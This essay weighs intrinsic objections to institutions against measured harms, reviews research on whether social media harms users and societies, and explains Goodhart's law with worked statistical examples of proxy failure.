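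The two views disagree when a free person faces a greater risk. Suppose a labourer in a violent town has a 5% chance each year of being robbed or beaten, and that this would be as serious as the master's interference. If only risk matters, the labourer is less free than the slave in this respect. Pettit would deny this, because the law protects the labourer's independence, even if badly, while it gives the slave none. Now suppose there is no risk, because the master would certainly never interfere, even if the slave insulted him daily. Carter and Kramer would then have nothing to object to, while Pettit would say the slave still lives as he likes only by his master's permission.

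Pettit's view also faces a difficulty, because interference is possible everywhere. A citizen's neighbours, for example, could gang up on him. Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* answers a version of this objection from Thomas Simpson. Republicans want the people to control the state so that it does not dominate them, but Simpson argues that a people united enough to do this also has dominating control over each individual. Pettit therefore needs to explain why only some possible interferences count as domination. If he excludes the neighbours because they are unlikely to act, he has accepted that probability matters after all.

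Niko Kolodny sympathizes with republicanism but, as Pettit reports, doubts that freedom as non-domination should have the role republicans give it. *The Pecking Order* (2023) instead explains the complaint against slavery as one about inferiority. Slavery ranks one person beneath another whether or not the superior is likely to act, whereas a citizen does not rank beneath neighbours merely because they could in theory form a gang. This seems the better explanation of why slavery would remain objectionable even if the master were certain never to harm the slave.

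### Equal votes and good laws

Philosophers of democracy have a similar dispute. Instrumentalists judge a political system by its results. Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), argues that democracy is just only insofar as it produces just outcomes, by standards independent of democracy. He argues this partly on the grounds that a vote is a share of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power, so people should distribute it in whatever way best protects everyone's rights.

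An instrumentalist can still firmly support democracy. Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy, and if elections and a free press prevent famines, that is a strong reason to have them. But this support depends on outcomes, so an instrumentalist would have to accept John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes if doing so reliably led to better laws.

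Proceduralists value the way a democracy makes decisions, apart from what it decides. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, often without noticing. So the people ruled by any group, however wise, have reason to suspect that its idea of the common good favours its own interests. Christiano argues that people can see that society treats them as equals only if each has an equal say. Kolodny's related defence of democracy is that equal influence prevents some citizens from ranking above others.

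David Estlund raised a well-known objection to proceduralists, who care only about fair procedure. If fairness were all that mattered, tossing a coin between two policies would do as well as holding an election, because a coin toss is perfectly fair to everyone. A proceduralist can answer that an election, unlike a coin toss, gives everybody a say. That answer works, but it means that the value lies in having a say rather than in fairness alone.

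If a council of experts always passed exactly the laws that voters would have passed, Arneson could not object to it, but Christiano and Kolodny could, because some people would rule and the others would obey. Arneson challenges them with a council that does better than voters, so that some innocent people would lose their liberty under equal voting but keep it under the council. It is hard to tell those people that they must be imprisoned so that everyone can have equal standing. This suggests that a political procedure can be objectionable in itself, but that the objection has to be weighed against other considerations and sometimes matters less than they do.

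### Markets in kidneys

Markets are a hard case because most people accept most of them but object to a few, such as markets in votes or kidneys, so buying and selling cannot always be objectionable. Debra Satz's *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) gives four criteria for calling a market "noxious". Two concern the market's sources, meaning the condition people are in when they enter it, and two concern its outcomes.

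| Satz's criterion | Concerns | Example from a kidney market |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Source | Sellers are desperate for money |
| Weak knowledge or agency | Source | Sellers do not understand the medical risks |
| Extreme harm to individuals | Outcome | Sellers fall ill and cannot work |
| Extreme harm to society | Outcome | Rich people come to see the poor as a supply of spare organs |

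All four are matters of degree, and a market can be noxious because it does very badly on one or fairly badly on several. Satz does not conclude that governments should ban every noxious market, since a ban can leave desperate people worse off.

An inspector could tell whether the first two criteria were met before any surgeon had operated, so they resemble internal features. It is less clear whether they are grounds for objection or only signs of harm. Desperate and ill-informed people often make bargains that hurt them, so both criteria are good signs. The test of whether vulnerability is also a ground is a desperate seller who recovers fully, pays off her debts and is glad she sold. A critic might say that the buyer still wronged her, without harming her, by exploiting her poverty. A defender of the market would answer that the poverty is objectionable and that the sale was her way out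 of it. The critic's position is weaker if the buyer paid generously, which suggests that much of the objection is to the terms of the sale rather than the seller's need.

Other critics object to what a market expresses. They say that putting a price on a kidney treats the human body as a commodity, even if everyone gains. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets Without Symbolic Limits* (2015) that the meaning of a sale is largely a social convention, and that conventions can be good or bad. They give the example of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who ate their dead as a mark of respect and so spread a fatal brain disease. Among the Fore, refusing to eat the dead did express disrespect, but they had an excellent reason to change what counted as respect. Similarly, if paying for kidneys would save many lives, Brennan and Jaworski think people should change the meaning they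 attach to payment rather than forbid it.

One might reply that a conventional meaning can still wrong someone. The meaning of an insult is also a convention, and people who know it should not use the word. Brennan and Jaworski can accept this where avoiding the offence does little harm, but it does great harm to a patient who will die waiting for a transplant. Their argument is persuasive against anyone who treats the symbolism of a market as decisive regardless of its outcomes, but it does not refute Satz's view, because none of her criteria depends on what a sale means. To answer her, they would have to show that the market could have informed sellers, decent prices and good medical care.

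### Signs of an immoral maze

Some writers list bad features without claiming that the features are bad in themselves. Robert Jackall's study *Moral Mazes* (1988) describes managers in large American corporations whose success depended more on pleasing superiors and avoiding blame than on doing good work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew on it for *How to Identify an Immoral Maze*, a 2020 post on LessWrong. He calls an organization a maze if it presses its middle managers to sacrifice their time, families and morality to get ahead. He wants to help people recognize a maze before they take a job in one.

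Mowshowitz suggests asking how many levels of hierarchy the organization has and whether its people have "skin in the game", meaning they personally bear the results of their decisions. He expects these two questions to provide most of the information. He would also ask whether people care about the outcome for its own sake, how they describe their jobs, whether the organization rewards excellence, and whether anyone has time to spare. Finally, he suggests watching how people behave.

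He explains why hierarchy matters by looking at who talks to whom. With three levels, every conversation between a manager and a subordinate includes either the head of the organization or someone who does its basic work, and both have reason to care about real results. With four levels, some middle managers manage other middle managers. With five, some people never deal directly with either the top or the bottom. With six, some of those people manage others in the same position, and their success can depend entirely on the impressions of people who are also far from the work.

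This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the signs is thin. Jackall's research supports the description of life inside some large companies, but it did not compare tall and flat organizations, so it cannot show how much each extra level matters. Mowshowitz adds that in his own jobs, including at a company he ran, every new layer of management brought more maze-like behaviour. But companies usually add layers as they grow, so growth may have been responsible. He also reports that one of Jackall's corporations had more than twenty ranks, but ranks are not the same as levels of management. Twenty levels would require over a million employees even if every manager had just two subordinates.

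These weaknesses matter less for Mowshowitz's purpose than they would for a regulator's. A job seeker who wrongly avoids a decent company loses one possible job, while a law against having more than four levels would break up thousands of decent companies. Mowshowitz also doesn't need to say that hierarchy wrongs anybody. He could recommend a company with ten levels if someone showed him that its managers were honest and contented.

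### Moving the feature somewhere harmless

We can test whether a critic objects to a feature in itself by asking whether she would still object to it in a setting where it cannot cause the effect she fears. This is often easier than asking her to imagine the original system without its harms, because such a setting sometimes exists.

For example, an order of chivalry may have many ranks, but if its members have no work to do and no promotions to compete for, the ranks cannot create a maze, and few people would worry about them. A museum may autoplay a short film on a loop all day, and nobody objects, because visitors get tired of standing and leave. Nobody minds the height of a parkway overpass when it crosses a footpath. So none of these three features is enough by itself to make a design or an institution objectionable.

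A test of whether something is objectionable in itself should remove only the feared effect and keep the people and their relations to one another. Miller imagines a gun floating in outer space and calls it value-neutral because nobody is there to use it or judge it. But a law permitting slavery would be just as harmless on an uninhabited planet, and that would not show that slavery is objectionable only for its effects. The test for slavery should keep the master and the slave but make it certain that the master will never interfere. Many people would still object to slavery in that case, although Carter and Kramer's objection would no longer apply.

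A critic may also still object because she has overlooked another effect. Someone who still dislikes the council of experts might fear that its subjects will become passive, which is also an outcome. She should imagine the council without that effect too, and ask herself whether she still objects.

Even an objection that survives every such change may be mistaken. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought that life insurance profaned death by putting a price on it. They could have still thought so after learning that it helped widows and did them no harm. The test would then show that they objected to the insurance itself, but it wouldn't show whether they were right.

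Suppose a company takes the ranking rule from its video feed and puts it in an app that closes after ten minutes a day. The rule still selects whatever will hold people's attention longest, but the app can no longer keep them up at night. A critic who was worried only about sleep has no complaint left. Another critic might still resent software that chooses each video to hold her attention rather than to give her something she wants. She would have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to novelists who end chapters on cliffhangers.

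## What measured harm can and cannot show: the case of social media

Social media should be a good test case for judging systems by their outcomes. Nearly five billion people use it, and Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, report that a search for the term finds more than 1.5 million publications since 2020. Yet researchers still disagree about whether it has made its users or their societies worse off. They disagree partly about the figures, but more often about which questions a given figure can be used to answer.

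### Surveys

The easiest way to look for harm is to ask many people how much they use social media and how they feel. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* (Hall, 2024) describes an analysis of 355,000 adolescents in which social media use explained at most 0.4% of the variance in wellbeing, a measure of how much the adolescents differed from one another. This corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If use and wellbeing both follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size would put about 52% of the heavier-using half of adolescents in the unhappier half, compared with 48% of the lighter-using half. Hall also cites a meta-analysis of 226 studies whose average correlation, 0.01, was indistinguishable from zero.

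A March 2026 review, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues), found a stronger association. It combined 153 longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression, 0.11 with thoughts or acts of self-injury, and 0.21 with problematic internet use. The link with depression remained when only the good-quality studies were included.

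A correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the variance. The psychologist Chris Ferguson says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* that effects this small could be noise from the studies' methods. But Teague and colleagues consider these effects comparable to those of physical inactivity or a poor diet, which few people would call trivial across a whole population.

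Neither figure shows what causes what. Amy Orben, who studies technology and young people at Cambridge, says in a comment on the same review that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. Only about a fifth of the review's effect sizes accounted for how the children were doing at the start. Hall cites a study of 84,000 people in the UK. It found that falls in wellbeing preceded heavier use in every age group, but heavier use preceded falls in wellbeing only in a few adolescent age groups.

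### Experiments in quitting

Experiments can settle the direction of cause because they assign people to quit at random. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), some users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group did so for only the first of those weeks. The study included 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.041 among Instagram users. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.) According to Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026), the researchers equate the improvement to about 3.8% more people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes".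 Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes tested.

Smaller trials tend to find larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, reports improvements of 0.22 standard deviations in depression, 0.19 in anxiety and 0.36 in wellbeing. Results varied widely between trials, most of which lasted one to three weeks. The gap between 0.22 and 0.06 probably has several causes. People know when they have given up an app and may expect to feel better, and researchers may be less likely to publish a small trial that found no effect.

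Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on the four most recent experiments. Researchers told young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and their mental health did not improve. But most participants exceeded their limits, and the experiments had only about 870 participants in total. Even if all of them were pooled into two groups of 435, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.19 standard deviations or larger. So these experiments could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Allcott and colleagues found.

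Governments worry most about younger teenagers, who seldom appear in such trials. All 32 studies in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), another meta-analysis, used college students or adults. In *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes trying three restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds in 309 families: a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, an overnight curfew, and removing the apps. Families reported the most consistent improvement in sleep under the curfew, although many teenagers simply used their phones earlier or later, according to the UK government's findings. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews* that the pilot had no control group and so could not test whether curfews improve wellbeing.

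Together, the experiments suggest that the average person who quits social media for a few weeks feels slightly better, by perhaps 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations. The largest trial's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

### Changing Facebook's feed

Other experiments kept people on the platform but changed what they saw. Between September and December 2020, researchers working with Meta altered the feeds of American Facebook users. Some saw posts in chronological order, some saw no reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. After an average of about six weeks, the researchers measured "affective polarization", which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

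According to the economist Tom Cunningham's summary of the results, none of the changes affected polarization by more than 0.03 standard deviations, and none of these effects was statistically significant. Removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States had risen by about 1.1 standard deviations over the previous four decades. The comparison may suggest but does not establish that Facebook had little to do with that rise.

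Cunningham argues that this conclusion does not follow. The experiments reduced participants' exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks. Their friends and relatives kept their usual feeds, and Facebook had already cut back partisan content before the experiments began. After allowing roughly for these differences, he guesses that social media's total effect is 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments would measure. If the effect in the experiments was 0.03 standard deviations, just too small to detect, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

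He goes further and says the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise in polarization. That would take a multiplier of about 37, well above his own estimate. But only a third of the period from 1978 to 2020 came after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. If polarization rose steadily, it rose about 0.37 standard deviations in those years, and a multiplier of 12 would be enough for social media to have caused all of that increase.

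These multipliers show what the experiments failed to rule out, and Cunningham himself doubts that social media is mainly to blame. Polarization was rising 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content, and polarization has not risen consistently across other countries with social media. This evidence is less rigorous than a randomized experiment, but it is more useful here because it covers whole populations over decades.

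### From one user to a whole society

An experiment on individuals measures what happens when a few people change while everyone else carries on as before. In an earlier Facebook experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, a message let users announce that they had voted and see which friends had done the same. It led to 60,000 more votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. Researchers who had compared only the people who saw the message with those who did not would have missed four-fifths of the effect.

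A worked example shows how an experiment can miss a collective effect entirely. Suppose a town has 1,000 teenagers, all on the same app. Using it makes each of them slightly worse off. Other people's use makes each of them much worse off, because hardly anyone goes to the park or gives parties any more. In standard deviations,

wellbeing = W₀ − 0.05*u* − 0.45*U*

where W₀ is a teenager's wellbeing in a town without the app, *u* is 1 if she uses it and 0 if she does not, and *U* is the share of the other teenagers who use it. With everyone on the app, each is 0.50 below W₀.

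Now 20 of them quit for an experiment. *U* falls to about 0.98 for everybody, so those who quit are 0.441 below W₀ and the rest are 0.491 below it. The measured benefit is 0.05, which is the effect of one person's own use. But if all 1,000 quit, each would gain 0.50, ten times as much. The effect of other people's use does not show up in the result because it lowers both groups equally.

The same result could also hide a collective benefit. If other people's use instead raised each teenager's wellbeing by 0.10, perhaps because the app made it easier to arrange to meet, the experiment would still find that quitting helps by 0.05. But removing the app from the town would leave everyone 0.05 worse off. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that interactions between people can amplify, dampen or reverse an individual effect. The gap between individual and collective effects is therefore a reason for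 uncertainty, and it supports neither side until someone measures the collective effect.

Most experiments are also short compared with the years people have spent on these platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine a researcher who tests whether the language app Duolingo works by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would hardly forget any of the language, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Smokers who quit are often irritable for the first two weeks, so a two-week trial might suggest that smoking improves mood. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, on the blog Shores of Academia, argues that Ferguson makes a similar mistake by treating withdrawal symptoms as evidence against harm.

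The evidence is mixed on whether effects build up over time. In the 2026 meta-analysis of 35 experiments, longer breaks from social media helped more with depression. But Teague and colleagues found that its association with depression was stronger over periods of up to a year than over longer ones, which is hard to reconcile with harm that slowly accumulates.

Researchers also have to decide in advance what to measure. This stops them from searching through dozens of outcomes for one that looks alarming, but they can miss an effect nobody thought of. In *Time to outgrow social media*, Avent says he thinks the main danger is that social media changes people's sense of what is normal and weakens their ability to reason together. In the Facebook experiments, researchers asked people how they felt about the two parties. They could not have detected a change in how politicians campaign, for example,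 because politicians would respond to the feeds of millions of voters, not those of the people in an experiment.

Finally, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. The average loss of 0.05 standard deviations from a teenager's own use could mean that all 1,000 teenagers lose a little, or that 950 lose nothing and 50 lose a whole standard deviation. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), believes that a small number of people use social media so compulsively that it seriously impairs their lives, but that "addiction" is the wrong word for the vast majority. Researchers can look for such a group only if they recruit enough of its members. Allcott and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that women under 25 account for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect.

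### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Economists usually estimate what a free service is worth to its users by finding out how much they would have to be paid to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used this method with college students to measure a collective effect of TikTok and Instagram. The students had incentives to answer honestly. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that those who used TikTok valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, but at only $39 if fewer people on campus used it.

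The researchers then asked what it would take for the students to accept everyone on campus, themselves included, losing TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students would have *paid* $24 for this to happen, and the figure rose to $43 when the researchers included students who did not use TikTok. When asked why they used something they wished would disappear, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which users would prefer that a product did not exist, but each would rather use it than go without it while others have it.

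A TikTok user would pay $55 to avoid being off the app while others are on it, and another $24 to have nobody on it. Together, these amounts mean that being the only one without TikTok is about $79 worse for her than being on a campus where nobody has it. The usual estimate of TikTok's value includes everything she would pay to avoid being left out, so it counts that loss as a benefit.

On the counterfactual account of harm, whether TikTok harms the average student depends on the alternative. It benefits her by $55 if the alternative is losing only her own account, but harms her by $24 if the alternative is a campus without TikTok. Researchers who study what happens when people quit a platform make the first comparison, while critics who want to ban or redesign a platform usually have something like the second in mind.

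The study covered only college students, and it measured what they wanted rather than their health. They would also have kept their other apps, so the result does not show that they would pay to get rid of social media altogether. Not everyone felt worse off because the platform existed. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users did. Still, the study refutes the argument that people must benefit from a product because they keep choosing it.

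### The charge of moral panic

Sceptics have heard alarms like this before. Eighteenth-century moralists warned that novels would corrupt young women, and Hall lists radio serials, comic books, the cinema and arcade games among the things once considered undeniably harmful to the young. In each case, critics inferred terrible effects from obvious features, such as violent pictures or the hours a child spent absorbed. These entertainments do not seem to have ruined the generations that grew up with them. Social media has similar features and attracts similar fears, so its critics need better evidence than their predecessors had.

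False alarms also do damage. Techdirt argues that bans and lawsuits aimed at all young people harm those whom social media helps, including some disabled children. In *Platform Temperance*, Read sympathizes with the critics and finds it natural to compare platforms with tobacco, but he worries that this language of health and morality easily turns into reactionary moral panic. He quotes the writer David Sessions, who thinks panic about technology is serving as a cover for social conservatism.

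But the history is less clear than sceptics suggest. Teague and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between video games and aggression, larger than the one between social media and depression. Tests suggested that publication bias had inflated the correlation, and it does not prove that games make children violent, but research has not simply dispelled the fear of video games. Avent adds that television may well have harmed society in some ways, even though it did not ruin the children who watched it. Most of the evidence against earlier fears concerns individuals, so it cannot rule out effects on whole societies any better than the evidence about social media can.

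That last reply leads to the sceptics' best argument. If critics can dismiss every null result because the study was too short, too narrow or too focused on individuals, then no result could count against them, and their claim of harm is empty. Avent comes close to this position, with arguments that a Victorian could also have made about novels. He says that studies of individuals "inevitably" miss the problems he cares about most, and that "you don't need research to see some of the really horrific things".

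Critics can't avoid the objection by accepting only the studies that support them. If a large effect in the Facebook experiments would have made a critic more confident that social media causes polarization, the absence of one should make her less confident. Her confidence may fall only slightly, because the experiments could easily have missed the effect she has in mind. But then a positive result from equally weak experiments should have raised it only slightly too, unless she thinks such experiments rarely produce false positives.

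### Judging the institution

Some critics reply that researchers are studying the wrong thing. Arachne Mag's *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom* argues that social media and smartphones together form a new institution, comparable to the state or the market, that is replacing older forms of communication. People exchange their attention for posts, platforms rank posts by how much attention they attract, and creators compete to make more of what ranks well. The companies then sell some of the attention to advertisers, who provide 97% of Meta's revenue. All of this can be established without an experiment. The mood of people who leave social media for six weeks is a poor basis for judging such an institution, just as the mood of people who stop shopping would be a poor basis for judging capitalism.

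The essay uses an example from the political scientist James C. Scott. Eighteenth-century foresters in Europe replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree because the state wanted timber. They had not realized how much the trees depended on the undergrowth and animals they had cleared away, and in the worst cases whole forests died. The example is a good reason for caution about redesigning a complex system to maximize one quantity. But its evidence against the foresters' plan is an outcome, the death of the trees.

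The same is true of much of the essay. It says social media is "corroding" friendship, education and politics, and most of it is evidence of these effects. For example, Americans spent over 20% less time socializing in person in 2023 than in 2003. The essay rightly points out that ordinary studies might miss social media's part in this, because they compare heavier and lighter users of the same generation, when the important difference may be between that generation and earlier ones. It also admits that the evidence is largely not causal. Other changes between 2003 and 2023, including the pandemic, could have contributed to the decline in socializing.

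It helps to separate the complaints that such a critique combines.

| Complaint | What would support it | If nobody is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Friends spend less time together because of social media | Comparisons of whole generations or communities | The complaint fails |
| Ranking by attention favours posts that cause fear and anger | Data on what platforms promote | Little remains, unless provoking people for profit wrongs them |
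| People stay only because others do | Choices like those of the TikTok users | The complaint fails, because being trapped is a way of being worse off |
| A few companies set the terms of public discussion and answer to nobody | Facts about ownership and control | The complaint remains |

The last complaint resembles Pettit's objection to the kindly master. A company that can change overnight who hears whom has that power even if it always uses it well. But newspaper owners have long had some of the same power, so the critic needs to explain the difference. She could say that readers can easily change newspapers but cannot easily leave a network that all their friends use. That is a good answer, but it relies on the product market trap, and therefore on evidence about what people lose when they leave.

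Avent quotes another complaint that does not depend on measured harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt says no design change could make it acceptable for girls going through puberty to post photographs of themselves for strangers to rate. Haidt also believes that this harms the girls, but a parent might object even if her daughter came to no harm, because children should not have to submit to that kind of judgment. A study of her daughter's mood could not show that she was wrong, because she would be objecting to how the platform treats her daughter. She would still need to explain how school beauty contests and child acting differ, or object to them too.

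### What a null result rules out

A well-run experiment that finds no effect shows that a particular change made little average difference to a particular outcome, over a certain period, while everyone else carried on as before. Such a result can refute some popular claims. If using Instagram made most people severely depressed and they recovered soon after stopping, the experiment by Allcott and colleagues would have found an effect far larger than 0.041 standard deviations. The Facebook experiments are similarly evidence against the claim that a chronological feed will make people noticeably less hostile to the other party within weeks. Anyone who wants a law requiring chronological feeds to reduce this hostility has to argue that they work only when everyone has them, or only after much longer.

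A null result is much weaker evidence against harm if participants did not follow their instructions or were too few, as in the experiments Dolan describes. It also does not rule out harm to a small minority, harm that takes years to develop or heal, or harm that arises only when nearly everyone uses a platform. An experiment's failure to exclude these possibilities does not make them more likely, and each needs its own evidence. The best evidence about collective harm would come from whole communities that start or stop using a platform. For instance, Facebook reached American colleges at different times, which let researchers compare entire campuses.

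National bans could provide a larger test. Australia's restrictions on under-16s took effect in December 2025, but Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months later. The ban had therefore not yet tested what happens when all of them leave. The UK also plans a ban, and DSIT's *Growing up online* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the young people who responded to its consultation agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026) describes plans to study the effects using two decades of data. Manga's *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (2026) reports that more than 300,000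 young people will take part.

Critics who believe in collective harm can answer the charge that their claim is empty by predicting now what such studies will find. A critic might predict that if most under-16s leave social media, within five years they will sleep longer, see their friends more often and report less depression than earlier trends would suggest. If teenagers obeyed the ban and none of this happened, the critic should give up most of her claim. Sceptics should make predictions too, because a country has no randomized control group and either side could blame an unwelcome result on something else that changed in those years.

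## Why proxies fail when people aim at them

Most of the social media studies measured how people felt without rewarding or punishing anyone for the results. If a regulator used the same surveys to set fines, companies would want better answers, and making users happier is only one way to get them. If it used a list of forbidden features, companies would want to change the listed features. In both cases, using the evidence this way can make it unreliable, even if it was good when nobody had a stake in it.

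### From monetary policy to police statistics

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation through the quantity of money. There are several ways to measure that quantity, depending on which bank deposits one includes, and each country tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most closely. *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces the economist Charles Goodhart's account of how many of these relationships with income had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property crash might have weakened all of them, but the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a joke and based it on a few observations rather than a theory.

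The American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in a paper he wrote in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. His example was police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Some also made bargains in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher who described this practice believed that many of the confessions were false. The figure improved, but burglars spent less time in prison and the police closed cases they had not solved.

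Campbell also compared votes with census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions against electoral fraud and few against a dishonest census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, and until recently hardly anything had depended on the census. So how far a figure can be trusted depends on what people could gain by changing it as well as on how carefully someone checks it.

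The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is stronger than Goodhart's remark about what tends to happen, and probably too strong, because a measure can get worse when it becomes a target and still be better than the alternatives.

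### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy and a goal can diverge. All four can affect a regulator of video feeds, whether she relies on a measure of harm or a list of features.

*Regressional* failure does not require bad behaviour. Every score contains some error, so the system with the best score has probably been lucky. Suppose the regulator surveys the users of a hundred feeds and rewards the feed whose users report the least distress. The winner is probably better than average, but its users probably also answered on good days, so they will probably report more distress next year. If the regulator instead counts how many of twenty known harmful features each feed has, the winner is likely to be a feed whose worst features are not among the twenty.

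In *extremal* failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Teenagers who sleep eight hours are generally better off than those who sleep six, but if a feed's users slept twelve, we would suspect that they were ill or depressed. A feature list can fail in the same way. One warning may make people think before they watch another video, but after forty they will learn to tap the screen without reading.

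*Causal* failure occurs when a regulator acts on the proxy and so breaks its connection with the goal. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students near the front get better grades and moves the weakest students there. Likewise, depressed teenagers may use an app at night because they cannot sleep. Locking the app at midnight would then reduce night-time use without reducing depression. Features can fail as proxies in the same way. If only careful companies remind users to take breaks, the reminder is a good sign of a careful company, but it stops being one once the regulator makes every company add it.

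*Adversarial* failure involves people whose aims differ from the regulator's. In the standard example, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them, though Manheim and Garrabrant are not sure this happened. A company that has to show falling distress could leave unhappy users out of the sample, or make the first survey look as bad as possible. Campbell mentions rumours that some remedial teaching programmes gave their initial tests in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would seem to gain more. A company judged against a list of features could replace endless scrolling with a page that stops after ten videos and loads ten more at a touch.

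The remedies differ too. Larger samples reduce regressional failure and experiments can reveal causal failure, but neither will stop a company from choosing its own survey participants.

### How much a high score is worth

A calculation shows how much of a high score is luck. Let *V* be how good a system really is and *e* the error in measuring it. Suppose they are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is *U* = *V* + *e*. The expected value of *V*, given a score of *u*, is

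E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*e*)) = *u*/2

A system that the regulator chooses because it scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2. True value and error vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of the score. Only about one system in 430 scores 4 or more. If the regulator could observe *V* directly, a system that ranked equally high would have a true value of about 2.8, which is about 0.8 more than she can expect when she relies on the proxy.

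A system with a true value of 2 is still far better than average, and one with a higher score would be better still. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Among systems with very high scores, the proxy gives hardly any guidance about which is best, but the true value of the selected systems keeps rising as the regulator demands a higher score.

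The benign result depends on large errors being extremely rare. An error distribution has heavy tails if very large errors are uncommon but much more common than under a bell curve. As a rough example, suppose that one score in a hundred is unreliable, perhaps because the company cheated, and that its error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Score | Expected true value if all scores are reliable | Expected true value if 1% of scores are unreliable |
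|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.1 |

Among systems that score 4, only about 7% have unreliable scores. The share is about 91% at 6 and nearly 100% at 8, because a system with a reliable score almost never scores that high. A regulator who insists on an 8 gets a system barely better than average, and she would get a much better one by accepting a 4.

This mixture only imitates a heavy tail, and at far higher scores the true value would slowly rise again. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an error that really has a heavy tail and is independent of the true value, which has a much lighter one. They prove that as the required score increases without limit, the expected true value falls back to the average for all systems, so extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. It is still unknown how often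 this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbots' answers and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails.

When errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, even a very good proxy can be dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rule of thumb for this case. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for a survey of wellbeing, the regulator should select no fewer than about the top half. With 0.99, she could narrow the selection to the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995.

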